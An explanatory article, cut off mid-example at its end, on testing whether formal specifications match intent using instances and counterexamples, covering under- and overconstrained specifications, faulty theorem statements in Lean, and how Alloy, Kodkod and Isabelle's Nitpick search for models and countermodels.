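# Using examples and counterexamples to test whether a formal specification says what was meant

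## What does it mean for a formal statement to permit or forbid too much?

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what a program, a system or a theorem must satisfy. The specification of a sorting routine might require that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. A theorem statement in a proof assistant is also a specification, because it fixes what a proof has to establish. A computer can check a program or a proof against a specification very reliably. That check doesn't show whether the specification is the one its author wanted, which people usually settle by reading the text closely and trying it on concrete cases.

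Several tools produce such cases automatically. Alloy, a language for modelling designs, includes a search engine. Nitpick and Quickcheck belong to the proof assistant Isabelle, and Plausible to the proof assistant Lean. Each takes a formal statement and looks for concrete cases that satisfy or break it. A case that satisfies the specification is an *instance*, and a case that makes a claimed property or a theorem false is a *counterexample*. A person can then compare these cases with the *intent*, which is what the author meant the specification to permit and forbid. The intent may be written in an informal text or exist only in the author's head.

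### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean has a small trusted core, the kernel, that checks every proof. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that it does not certify that the statement matches the problem someone set out to formalize. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It describes four increasingly strict checks, the last of which uses a tool called comparator to build the proof in a sandbox and replay it through the kernel. All four assume that the formal statement is the right one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated proposition in Lean and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. A proof of it establishes that proposition,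 which may not be the Riemann hypothesis.

Verified software has the same gap. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes an example from IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. IronFleet's implementation carried out each client request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Researchers studying the system wrote a small patch that turned off the removal of duplicate requests. The patched system still passed verification, even though IronFleet's designers would certainly have considered its behavior a bug.

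A tool could find such omissions mechanically if it had the intent in a form it could compute with, but it rarely does. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the only oracle for a specification is the user. An oracle is whoever or whatever decides whether a concrete case agrees with the intent. Much research uses a set of tests or a model answer in place of the user, but then the verdict is only as good as the tests or the answer.

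### Two ways to miss the intent

A specification permits a set of cases $P$, and its author intends to permit a set of cases $I$. For a program, a case is an input together with an output. The specification is *underconstrained* if it permits at least one case that the author intends to forbid, so that $P \setminus I$ is non-empty. It is *overconstrained* if it forbids at least one case that the author intends to permit, so that $I \setminus P$ is non-empty. It matches the intent when both differences are empty, so that $P = I$.

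*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of finding the last descent in an array, meaning the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. The answer is −1 if there is no descent. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the correct answer is 1, since 0 is smaller than 6. A language model wrote a specification that permits the correct answer for every array but also permits −1 for arrays that have a descent. This specification is underconstrained, because a program that wrongly returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] would satisfy it. A specification that always required the answer to be the largest index of a descent would be overconstrained. It would permit only correct answers, but it would forbid the correct answer of −1 for [1, 2, 3], which has no descent.

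Authors use "sound" and "complete" for these properties but disagree on which is which, so readers should check each author's definitions. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if everything it permits is intended. Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. The specification that permits −1 is therefore complete but unsound in Dai and colleagues' terms, and sound but incomplete in Lahiri's. *SpecRL* (2026) uses the terms as Lahiri does but compares the specification with an existing program, which may itself differ from what anyone wanted.

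The two set differences are independent, so one specification can have both faults. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, show a draft specification with both, for a task that asks whether an array could result from rotating a sorted one. The draft has a precondition, which defines what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which defines what it must guarantee about its output. The precondition requires more than one element, so it excludes the array [5], which the task covers. The postcondition requires the array to be a rotated sorted one *if* the result is true, when it should use "if and only if". A program that always returns false therefore satisfies it, even on [1, 2, 3], where the correct result is true.

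Specifications often forbid too much and permit too much at the same time, at least when beginners write them. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) classified about 93,000 exercise submissions from people learning Alloy, and 23.28% were both over- and underconstrained, more than had either fault alone. This is not very surprising, because someone who misunderstands a condition will usually write one that excludes some intended cases and admits some unintended ones.

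Preconditions and postconditions can each permit or forbid too much. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) illustrates this with a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted array. A precondition that requires strictly increasing elements excludes valid arrays with duplicates, while one that checks only the array's length allows unsorted arrays. A postcondition that doesn't allow the answer −1 forbids the correct result when the value is absent, and one that accepts any position where the value occurs permits later occurrences as well as the first.

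Silva and colleagues call a specification *weak* if it permits more than one output for some admissible input, and *strong* if there are admissible inputs and it permits exactly one output for each. A machine can decide whether a specification is weak or strong, and the result is often a good proxy for comparing the specification with intent. One of their examples is meant to compute the least number of rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only a non-negative result, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Because the definitions don't depend on intent, however, a specification that forces a unique wrong answer counts as strong, and the correct specification of a task such as "return any element that occurs twice" counts as weak, since some inputs have several right answers.

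### Why strength reverses in "if H then C"

Theorem statements usually have the form "if H then C", with hypotheses H and a conclusion C, and it is easy to confuse which faults in the hypotheses make the theorem too strong and which make it too weak. The statement permits every case in which H fails or C holds. This is the set $\overline{H} \cup C$, where $\overline{H}$ is everything outside H. Each hypothesis exempts some cases from having to satisfy the conclusion, so deleting one makes the theorem claim more, because the conclusion must then hold in those cases too. Hypotheses that are too loose therefore make the theorem too strong, and hypotheses that are too restrictive make it too weak.

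A missing hypothesis can make a formal statement impossible to prove, as happened with an olympiad problem formalized for the benchmark CombiBench. In the problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false. The corrected version adds the hypothesis that the points are distinct.

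Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who report this case, also describe statements with missing hypotheses as generally weaker than intended and easier to prove. Dropping a hypothesis actually makes a statement stronger and generally harder to prove, as their own example of the 997 points shows. Their description does fit statements that are missing part of the *conclusion*. An inequality problem that also asks when equality holds, for example, gets easier without the second part. A missing hypothesis doesn't always make a statement false, either. They cite a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space $V$ is finite-dimensional, and say that the theorem needs it. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the kernel of a linear map only in zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the kernel works, and with the axiom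 of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include, every subspace has a complement in any dimension. The formal statement is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's.

At the other extreme, the hypotheses contradict each other. The theorem is then *vacuous*, meaning that it is true only because no case satisfies its hypotheses. Another CombiBench problem concerned an infinite periodic word with minimal period N. The formalization expressed minimality as the condition that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean, zero is a natural number and every word has period zero, so nothing could satisfy the hypotheses, and any conclusion followed from them. Such contradictions can be hard to see by reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a formalized statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals in which a hypothesis about the completeness of a list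 of zeros contradicted another about their order. A language model had compared an English rendering of the statement with the source and judged the statement faithful. Someone noticed the contradiction only when reviewing the proof.

### Three versions of one theorem

The extreme value theorem puts these faults side by side. In Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, the informal sentence is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, and three Lean statements compete to express it. In each of them K is a compact set of real numbers and f is a real-valued function that is continuous on K. In ordinary notation the rest reads:

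- Faithful: if $K \neq \emptyset$, then $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$.
- Without non-emptiness: $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$.
- With swapped quantifiers: if $K \neq \emptyset$, then $\forall y \in K\ \exists x \in K,\ f(y) \le f(x)$.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed. In the faithful version, K contains a point x where the function's value is at least as large as at every other point of K. The version without non-emptiness also covers the empty set, which is compact but contains no such x, so this one counterexample makes the statement false. Yet this version is the most literal translation of the three, because the word "non-empty" is also missing from the English sentence, and mathematicians supply it without noticing.

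The version with swapped quantifiers lets x depend on y. It is true because we can take x = y for each y, and $f(y) \le f(y)$. This proof uses neither continuity nor compactness, and the statement does not imply that f attains a maximum.

Comparing the sets of permitted cases does not distinguish the faithful theorem from the swapped one, because both hold in every case, the swapped one trivially. The difference appears when their conclusions are compared without the hypotheses. If K is the open interval from 0 to 1 and $f(x) = x$, the faithful conclusion fails, since every point in K has a larger one in K and f therefore has no maximum. The swapped conclusion still holds, so as a description of "f attains its maximum on K" it is underconstrained in the sense defined above.

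The formal definition that Mohammad and Sheikh propose has the same problem. They count a formalization as faithful if the background theory proves it equivalent to nearly all the readings that competent mathematicians would accept. But Lean's mathematical library is strong enough to prove both the faithful and the swapped versions, and any two provable statements are provably equivalent. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts the swapped version as faithful, even though that example motivates the definition. Their tool gives each proof attempt at most 30 seconds, so in practice it presumably detects what follows *easily* from a statement, which is a different and vaguer criterion.

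### What a user can ask of a tool

A user can ask a tool for a case that satisfies the statement, a case that refutes it, or a report that a search found none. *FLACK* (2021), a paper on locating errors in Alloy models, defines the two searches precisely. For a model M and a property p, one search looks for a structure in which M and p both hold, and the other looks for a structure in which M holds and p fails. Both stay within a *scope*, a limit on the number of objects of each kind, so failing to find a structure doesn't rule out one in a larger scope. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026), which compares student answers in Alloy with a reference answer, treats the absence of any disagreement as evidence only within the chosen bounds.

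| Fault | Find a satisfying case | Find a refuting case | Report that none was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model or postcondition permits an unwanted case | Exposes it, if a person recognises the case as unwanted | Only against a stated property that the case violates | Does not expose it |
| A model or postcondition forbids a wanted case | Does not expose it: the case never appears | Only against a reference version that permits the case | Exposes it, if someone asks for that very case |
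| A theorem lacks a hypothesis and is false | Does not expose it | Exposes it, if a counterexample lies within reach | Does not expose it |
| A theorem has contradictory hypotheses | Does not expose it | Does not expose it: no counterexample exists | Suggests it, after a search for a case satisfying the hypotheses |
| A theorem is true but weaker than intended | At best for the conclusion taken alone | Does not expose it: no counterexample exists | Does not expose it |

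Most of the entries depend on somebody knowing what to ask or what to look for. But if the extreme value theorem is stated without requiring the set to be non-empty, the empty set refutes it whether or not the user had thought of that case, because the statement itself determines what counts as a counterexample. For the other faults, the tool only supplies cases, and someone has to judge whether the specification should allow them.

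The last row matters most for anyone who relies on counterexample search. A true statement has no counterexample, so the search finds none for either the swapped extreme value theorem or the faithful one, even with a larger scope or more computing time. Proof attempts also expose one kind of error more readily than the other. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports on AI agents translating a textbook into Lean. When an agent left out a side condition, later proofs got stuck, and the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. When a statement was too loose, the lemmas built on it were easy to prove, so the work continued. Something similar happened with a problem of Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues,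 nobody noticed the error until Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, found a trivial proof.

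## How does Alloy find instances and counterexamples?

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, developed Alloy and its search engine, the Alloy Analyzer, with several colleagues. He described Alloy as an attempt to combine the best features of two older notations, Z and the Object Constraint Language (quoted in Simons and Fernández y Fernández, 2005, *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations*). Z is a specification language based on set theory, and the Object Constraint Language adds precise conditions to UML software diagrams.

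Before Alloy, Jackson had worked on a model finder called Nitpick (not the Isabelle tool that now has that name), which could search for relations between objects. Torlak and Jackson recall in *Kodkod* (2007) that it scaled poorly and had no quantifiers, so a user could not write "for every node". Alloy added quantifiers and used a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. Since version 4, Alloy has used Kodkod, a separate model finder that other tools can also use, to do the translation for the solver.

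### The language

An Alloy model declares sets of objects and relations between them, and then constrains them. This one describes nodes that may have a left and a right child:

```
sig Node {
  left:  lone Node,
  right: lone Node
}

fact NoCycles {
  no n: Node | n in n.^(left + right)
}

pred twoChildren {
  some n: Node | some n.left and some n.right
}

assert OneParent {
  all n: Node | lone (left + right).n
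}

run twoChildren for exactly 3 Node
check OneParent for exactly 3 Node
```

A *signature*, which starts with `sig`, declares a set, here the set of nodes. Its members are *atoms*, which have no properties except the relations that connect them. The *fields* `left` and `right` are each a relation, meaning a set of parent-child pairs, although they look like the fields of a record in a programming language. The word `lone` allows each node at most one child in that field. With `one`, every node would need exactly one, and with `set` it could have any number.

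Alloy treats everything as a relation. A set is a relation with one column, and a single object is a set with one member. Torlak (2009) points out in *A Constraint Solver for Software Engineering* that this removes the need for undefined values. If a node `n` has no left child, `n.left` is the empty set.

The dot operator follows a relation. `n.left` is the set of left children of n, and `(left + right).n` follows both relations backwards to give the parents of n. The operator `^` applies a relation one or more times, so `n.^(left + right)` is the set of all descendants of n.

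A *fact* is a constraint that every instance must satisfy. For example, the fact `NoCycles` requires that no node be its own descendant. A *predicate* is a named constraint that applies only where the user invokes it. An *assertion* is a claim that should follow from the facts, and it doesn't restrict the instances.

The last two lines are commands. `run` looks for an instance that satisfies the predicate, and `check` looks for a counterexample to the assertion. Both have a scope of exactly three nodes, while `for 3` would allow up to three. Users rely on the *small scope hypothesis*, the idea that most errors show up in small cases.

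### One run and one check

The Analyzer draws its results as boxes with labelled arrows between them, and it can also list the pairs in each relation. For the `run` command above, the listing could look like this, in slightly simplified form:

```
Instance found. Predicate is consistent.
Node    Node0, Node1, Node2
left    Node2->Node1
right   Node2->Node0
```

The picture shows Node2 at the top, with Node1 as its left child and Node0 as its right child. This is the sort of tree that most people would have in mind, and it confirms that the facts and the predicate don't contradict each other. The `check` command could produce this:

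```
Counterexample found. Assertion is invalid.
Node    Node0, Node1, Node2
left    Node1->Node2, Node2->Node0
right   Node1->Node0
```

Now Node1 is at the top. Its left child is Node2 and its right child is Node0, which is also the left child of Node2. There is no cycle, but Node0 has two parents, so the assertion fails.

If the model is meant to describe binary trees, it is underconstrained, and the author can turn `OneParent` into a fact. If nodes may share a child, the assertion was wrong and the model can stay as it is. Even with `OneParent` as a fact, the model permits a node whose left and right fields hold the same child. Requiring `n.left != n.right` would rule out such nodes, but it would also forbid leaves, because their two empty fields are equal.

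A check can also compare two definitions of the same concept. Li, Shannon and colleagues (2006), in *Analyzing the Uses of a Software Modeling Tool*, describe a student who wanted to confirm that two textbook definitions of a tree agree. One defines a tree as a connected graph without cycles, and the other as a connected graph with one fewer edge than vertices, which the student wrote as `#E = #V - 1`. The check produced a counterexample because the model stored every undirected edge as two pairs, one in each direction. Two vertices joined by an edge therefore had an `#E` of 2 where the formula required 1. The student changed the right-hand side to `#V + #V - 2`, and the definitions then agreed on all graphs with up to three vertices. The check would not have revealed the mistake with a scope of one, since a single vertex without edges satisfies both versions of the formula.

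The check in that example exposed a mistake in a definition, but a check can also expose a mistake in a fact. The state machine model in *FLACK* contains the fact that every state without outgoing transitions is a stop state. The model's author had also meant to require the converse, that a stop state has no outgoing transitions. The assertion that no transition leaves a stop state therefore failed, and the counterexample had four states, with a transition from the stop state back to an earlier one.

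### From relations to true and false

Alloy handles `run` and `check` in the same way, by searching for a solution to a formula. For `run`, the formula consists of the facts and the predicate. For `check`, it consists of the facts and the negation of the assertion, so a solution is a counterexample.

Kodkod starts from a list of atoms, here Node0, Node1 and Node2, and two bounds for each relation. The lower bound contains the tuples that the relation must include, and the upper bound contains those it may include. (A tuple is a single atom for a set and a pair for a field.) Because the scope is exactly three nodes, both bounds of `Node` contain all three atoms, so its value is fixed. For `left`, the lower bound is empty and the upper bound contains all $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs. Kodkod creates a true/false variable for every tuple that is in the upper bound but not in the lower one.

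Let $l_{ij}$ be true when the left child of Node$i$ is Node$j$, and let $r_{ij}$ be the same for the right child. With three nodes, the two fields require 18 variables. Five nodes would require 50 and ten would require 200, which is why people keep scopes small.

The constraints become formulas over these variables. At most one left child for Node0 means that no two of its three variables are true together:

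$$\neg(l_{00} \wedge l_{01}) \;\wedge\; \neg(l_{00} \wedge l_{02}) \;\wedge\; \neg(l_{01} \wedge l_{02})$$

The other nodes and the other field need the same three conditions, which gives 18 in total.

Alloy can eliminate quantifiers because the number of atoms is finite. "For all nodes" becomes an "and" over Node0, Node1 and Node2, and "for some node" becomes an "or". If the scope also allowed instances with fewer than three nodes, each part would include a condition that its atom exists.

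To translate `NoCycles`, let $c_{ij}$ stand for $l_{ij} \vee r_{ij}$, so that it is true when Node$j$ is a child of Node$i$ on either side. Node0 is its own descendant if a path of one, two or three steps leads back to it, and the fact rules out all of these:

$$\neg\big(c_{00} \vee (c_{01} \wedge c_{10}) \vee (c_{02} \wedge c_{20}) \vee (c_{01} \wedge c_{12} \wedge c_{20}) \vee (c_{02} \wedge c_{21} \wedge c_{10})\big)$$

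Kodkod builds such formulas by matrix multiplication. It arranges the $c_{ij}$ in a three-by-three matrix and multiplies the matrix by itself, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. An entry of the product is true when a two-step path connects the corresponding nodes, and further products cover longer paths.

The negated assertion requires some node to have two different parents. For Node0, that is

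$$(c_{00} \wedge c_{10}) \vee (c_{00} \wedge c_{20}) \vee (c_{10} \wedge c_{20})$$

and an "or" connects this with the corresponding formulas for Node1 and Node2.

Expanding quantifiers produces a lot of repetition. Torlak's example is a rule that no two directories share any contents. With two directories, the rule expands into four cases, two of which are the same comparison in opposite order. Kodkod detects many such duplicates and stores each only once. Torlak compared Kodkod with the older translator in Alloy 3 on 30 problems. Alloy 3 ran out of time or memory on 11, and on the others it took about 25 times as long as Kodkod on average to produce the formula.

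SAT solvers usually take a formula in *conjunctive normal form*, a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Rewriting a formula this way introduces auxiliary variables. For a small model of linked lists in *REACH* (Jovanovic and Sullivan, 2021), with up to three lists and three nodes, the formula has 491 clauses and 325 variables, including 24 primary variables, which represent tuples. The Analyzer took 22 milliseconds to build this formula and 11 to find an instance.

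If the solver finds a solution, Kodkod translates it back into an instance. In the counterexample above, $l_{12}$, $l_{20}$ and $r_{10}$ are true and the other 15 variables are false. Each true variable becomes an arrow in the picture. To find another instance, Kodkod adds a clause that requires at least one primary variable to differ from the previous solution, and calls the solver again. The order in which instances appear depends on the solver, so a large and confusing one may come before a simple one. Jovanovic and Sullivan wrote REACH, an extension of the Analyzer, to list smaller instances first.

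If the formula has no solution, no such instance exists within the scope. Kodkod can also extract a minimal set of conflicting constraints, so the user knows which constraints to examine.

### How many cases there are, and how many are really different

Without constraints, the 18 variables for three nodes have $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ valuations, meaning ways to make each variable true or false. Allowing at most one child per field leaves $4^6 = 4{,}096$, because each of the six fields, two per node, is either empty or holds one of the three nodes.

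Many of these differ only in the names of the nodes. An Alloy user can't refer to Node0 in particular, so the names carry no meaning. Renaming the atoms in a structure never changes whether it satisfies the constraints. Torlak and Jackson call such a renaming a *symmetry*. Three nodes have $3! = 6$ renamings, including the one that changes nothing. Each node in the counterexample above has a different role, so the six renamings produce six different valuations, which a person would regard as the same picture.

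| Structures with exactly three nodes | Valuations | Different up to renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrestricted relations | 262,144 | 44,224 |
| At most one child per field | 4,096 | 720 |
| The same, without cycles | 142 | 26 |
| The same, with a node that has two parents | 63 | 12 |

The bottom row contains the counterexamples to `OneParent`. The numbers on the right are a little more than a sixth of those on the left, because certain renamings leave some structures unchanged. For example, renaming has no effect on a structure in which no node has any children.

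*Symmetry breaking* adds a constraint that keeps at least one valuation from each group of renamings and excludes many of the others. A common method writes the variables' values in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones, and rejects a valuation if some renaming produces a smaller string. In the counterexample, the rows for `left` are 000, 001 and 100. Swapping the names Node0 and Node1 changes the rows to 001, 000 and 010. The first 1 is now in third place instead of sixth, so the string is larger and the solver can skip this version. Because the constraint is part of the formula, the solver can often reject many valuations at once after setting only a few variables.

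This matters most when there is no solution, since the solver then has to rule out every case. Torlak and Jackson use the pigeonhole principle as a test: n pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n − 1. The pigeons are interchangeable, and so are the holes. Kodkod took less than a second on a version with 39 atoms, whereas Paradox, another SAT-based model finder, had not finished after five minutes. Torlak and Jackson attribute the difference to Kodkod's better detection of symmetries.

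Atoms are interchangeable only if nothing in the problem singles one of them out. Kodkod, unlike Alloy, lets users name individual atoms. In one of Torlak and Jackson's examples, two traffic lights can each be green, yellow or red, and at most one may be green. Swapping yellow and red doesn't change which combinations are allowed, but swapping green with either of them does.

Alloy usually leaves some duplicates because a constraint that compared each valuation with every renaming would be very long. *CRNs Exposed* (2019), which uses Alloy to generate chemical reaction networks, describes the default symmetry breaking as effective in practice but not guaranteed to remove every duplicate. The figures for REACH include a small example, a model in which each list points to at most one first node, each node points to at most one next node, and no list may lead into a cycle. REACH found 38 instances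 in which the larger of the two sets has exactly two members, but a count by hand gives only 37 that differ in more than names. The extra one is probably a case with two lists that start at different nodes, where one node points to the other. Swapping both the lists and the nodes produces an equivalent case, but a constraint that tests only one swap at a time doesn't detect the equivalence.

### Behaviour over time

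The tree model describes a single state. Many specifications describe how a system changes, but Alloy had no built-in way to express this before version 6, so users had to model the states explicitly. In a well-known address book example, the atoms of the signature Book represent successive states of one address book rather than different books, as a reply in the Alloy forum thread *Software Abstractions Example With Alloy 6* explains.

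Alloy 6 builds time into the language, using features that first appeared in an extension of Alloy called Electrum. According to AlloyTools' documentation, *Alloy 6*, the keyword `var` marks a signature or field that can change, and a quote mark after an expression, as in `left'`, gives the expression's value in the next state. Operators such as `always` and `eventually` express conditions on later states, and others such as `once` refer to earlier ones.

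An instance is now a *trace*, an infinite sequence of states. The Analyzer represents it as a finite sequence whose last state loops back to an earlier one or to itself. The scope limits the number of atoms and the number of steps, which is at most ten by default. When the search uses a SAT solver, every tuple that can change needs a separate variable for each state, so longer traces make the formula larger.

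In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan show how easily a condition on time goes wrong. The exercise is to require that a protected file is never in the trash, and one learner wrote:

```
no Protected & Trash
```

The `&` operator gives the files that two sets have in common. Without a temporal operator, the condition applies only to the first state. The first instance the Analyzer displayed had a protected file in the trash one step later. Adding `always` at the beginning corrects the condition.

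The Alloy 6 Visualizer shows two consecutive states side by side, with the whole trace above them. It also lets the user choose how the next instance should differ. For example, "New init" requests a different initial state, and "New fork" keeps the trace up to the current state but continues it differently. Users can therefore explore a particular moment more easily than in earlier versions, where they could only request the next solution.

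Users can remove the limit on steps but not the limit on atoms. With the time scope `1.. steps`, Alloy searches traces of every length using one of two external model checkers, NuSMV or nuXmv, which users have to install themselves. Because the number of atoms is fixed, there are finitely many states, so in theory the search always ends. AlloyTools warns that this unlimited search may take very long or run out of memory, and recommends it for checking assertions on small models once a search with limited steps no longer finds counterexamples.

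## How does Nitpick find countermodels in Isabelle?

Once an Alloy user has chosen a scope, every set in the model is finite. But statements in the proof assistant Isabelle are often about all natural numbers or all lists, so a finite search can't cover them directly. Isabelle/HOL is the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and properties as well as single objects. Every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "list of natural numbers".

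Nitpick searches for countermodels to statements in this logic. A countermodel is a counterexample in the form of a whole mathematical structure, with a set of objects for each type and a value for each constant and function. Jasmin Blanchette developed the tool at the Technical University of Munich, and according to its project page, it has been part of Isabelle since version 2009-1. A user enters `nitpick` below a statement, or lets Isabelle run it on every new theorem. Citing anecdotal evidence, Blanchette and Nipkow remark in *Nitpick* (2010) that most "theorems" seem to be false when people first give them to a proof assistant, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption.

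### Searching one size at a time

To test a statement, Nitpick negates it, adds the relevant definitions and axioms, and translates everything for Kodkod, the model finder behind Alloy. Nitpick fixes the number of elements in each type, and Kodkod searches for a structure of that size in which the statement fails. If the statement leaves a type unspecified, Nitpick tries sizes from 1 to 10 by default.

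In *Picking Nits*, Nitpick's user guide, Blanchette gives an example with the operator THE. If a set A has exactly one element, "THE y in A" is that element. Otherwise the logic doesn't fix its value. Blanchette tests the claim that "THE y in A" belongs to A whenever A is nonempty. This holds if the type has one or two elements, because then A either has a single element or contains everything. For a type with three elements, Nitpick took about a second to find a countermodel in which A contains $a_2$ and $a_3$, and "THE y in A" is $a_1$. After Blanchette changed the hypothesis to say that A has exactly one element, Nitpick found no countermodel with up to 50 elements, and an automatic prover then proved the claim.

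Functions make this kind of search slow, because there are $|\tau|^{|\sigma|}$ functions from a type σ with $|\sigma|$ elements to a type τ with $|\tau|$ elements. For two types with ten elements each, that is ten billion. Kodkod also can't pass a function as an argument to another function, so Nitpick may have to represent the argument as a list of values, one for each possible input. It often avoids this by making a copy of the outer function with the argument built in. For example, `map f xs` applies the same f to every element of the list xs, so Nitpick can build f into its own version of `map`.

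### What happens when the natural numbers stop at K

The natural numbers have no finite model, so Nitpick keeps only the numbers $0, 1, \ldots, K-1$ and replaces all others with a single undefined value, which it prints as "?". With K = 4, the successor of 2 is 3, but the successor of 3 and the sum 2 + 2 are both ?.

Statements about undefined values can be undefined too, so there are three truth values: True, False and ?. An "and" with one false part is False whatever the other part is, and an "or" with one true part is True. If the missing information could change the result, the result is ?. Nitpick treats a claim about all natural numbers roughly as

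$$P(0) \wedge P(1) \wedge \cdots \wedge P(K-1) \wedge P(?)$$

and a claim that some number has a property as the same list joined by "or". With K = 4, this gives:

| Claim | Actually | Value in the search | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every n is at most 2 | False | False | 3 is a counterexample |
| Every n is at most 3 | False | ? | The first counterexample, 4, is out of reach |
| Some n equals 2 | True | True | 2 is an example |
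| Some n equals its own successor | False | ? | A larger n might do so, as far as the search can tell |

When the whole statement evaluates to False, Nitpick reports a *genuine* counterexample. The numbers it left out can't make the statement true, so the counterexample also holds for the full, infinite type. In the second row, a larger K is enough to find a genuine counterexample.

In the last row, no K is enough, because refuting a claim that some number has a property requires showing that every number lacks it, and the search checks at most K numbers. Blanchette's example is the claim that some n and its successor are both even. With the numbers from 0 to 49, Nitpick found no genuine counterexample because it couldn't rule out a suitable n from 50 upwards. It found one when he changed the claim to "some n up to 49". The successor of 49 is undefined, but 49 is odd, which already makes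 the "and" False. By the same rules, a limit of 48 with the numbers from 0 to 48 would give ?, since 48 is even and its successor is undefined.

A hypothesis about all natural numbers causes the same trouble, because a counterexample must make the hypotheses true. An example is the claim "if no number equals its own successor, then P", where P is any proposition. The hypothesis is true, so the claim is false when P is false. In the search, however, the hypothesis evaluates to ?, and "? implies False" is also ?.

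In these cases Nitpick can fall back on a second mode, which restricts the quantifiers to the numbers it has kept. This mode is unsound, so it can report a counterexample to a true claim. For example, "Some number is at least 50" fails if the numbers stop at 49. Nitpick therefore labels the mode's results *potentially spurious*. The user can check such a result with `auto`, one of Isabelle's automatic proof methods, which confirmed that the counterexample to the claim about successors was genuine.

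Users have to trust Nitpick when it labels a counterexample "genuine". Isabelle checks every proof with a small kernel, but Blanchette, Weber and colleagues point out in *Nitpicking C++ Concurrency* (2011) that no such check covers Nitpick's results. Users can send genuine counterexamples to `auto` as well, although Blanchette warns that `auto` usually fails to establish whether they are correct.

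Nitpick can also miss very simple counterexamples. The statement `P Suc` claims that the successor function has every property P, which is false. Nitpick finds no counterexample because the largest number in its finite search never has a successor, and P applied to an incompletely defined function evaluates to ?. For the same claim about addition, Nitpick finds a counterexample when 0 is the only number, since 0 + 0 = 0 and addition is fully defined. With 0 and 1 it finds none, because 1 + 1 is undefined. Searching with more numbers can therefore miss a counterexample that Nitpick finds with fewer, although Blanchette describes this as an exception.

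### Lists and recursive definitions

Nitpick restricts other infinite types to finite subsets in much the same way. For lists, it chooses a small collection that contains the tail of every list in it, because each list is built from its tail. With three possible elements, there are twelve such collections of three lists, and the SAT solver determines which of them, if any, yields a counterexample.

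One of Blanchette's examples is the claim that adding two elements to the end of a list doesn't change its first element. The counterexample is the empty list, which has no first element until the new ones are added. In Isabelle, "the first element of the empty list" still has some value, but the logic doesn't specify which. Whoever wrote the claim probably just forgot to require a non-empty list.

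Users can also define a property by rules. For example, 0 is even, n + 2 is even if n is even, and nothing else is even. The last part is hard to express for a finite search, so Nitpick first tries an equation instead: n is even exactly when n is 0 or n = m + 2 for some even m. Only the set of even numbers satisfies this equation, because each step from n to m leads to a smaller number. Blanchette and Nipkow estimate that this method works for about half of such definitions in practice.

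The even numbers can also be defined by saying that 0 and 2 are even and that the sum of two even numbers is even. The corresponding equation alone would let 1 count as even, because the set of *all* natural numbers also satisfies it (1 = 1 + 0). Nitpick therefore builds up the set in rounds, starting with 0 and 2, then adding 4, then 6 and 8. Any number it reaches is certainly even, and the others remain unknown (?). Nitpick can show that a number is *not* even by finding any solution of the equation that leaves it out, because every solution contains all the even numbers.

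With this definition, Blanchette tested the claim that if n − 2 is even, then n is even. Nitpick found the counterexample n = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Isabelle stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0, which is even. The claim holds for ordinary integers, and someone reading the formula could easily overlook the difference.

### Asking for a model instead

With the option `satisfy`, Nitpick looks for a structure in which a formula is true. Blanchette and colleagues asked for a list that equals its own reverse and has exactly two different elements, and Nitpick returned $[a_1, a_2, a_1]$ almost at once. This option corresponds to Alloy's `run`, and an ordinary call to Nitpick corresponds to `check`.

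The same kind of search can test whether a set of assumptions is consistent. Isabelle users often collect assumptions in a *locale*, a named context for the theorems that depend on them. Inside the locale, the user states the lemma `False` and calls `nitpick`. A counterexample to `False` is a structure in which all the assumptions hold, so finding one shows that the theorems in the locale are not vacuous. If Nitpick finds none, Blanchette takes this only as a sign that the assumptions may contradict each other.

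Nitpick may find no genuine model of a consistent locale, because an assumption about all natural numbers usually evaluates to ? (unknown) even when it is trivially true. This consistency test works best when the assumptions concern types whose size the user can choose freely.

### A hotel with a flaw and a planted bug

Blanchette and Nipkow tried Nitpick on two systems that the older tools in Isabelle couldn't handle. One was a model of hotel key cards, based on an Alloy specification by Daniel Jackson. Each card holds an old key and a new key. A lock opens if its current key matches either of them, and it then stores the card's new key. A room counts as safe once its owner has entered it while it was empty, and the claim is that only the owner can be in a safe room.

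They limited the search to one room and two guests, and within seconds Nitpick found a state that violates the claim. They reconstructed how the hotel could get there:

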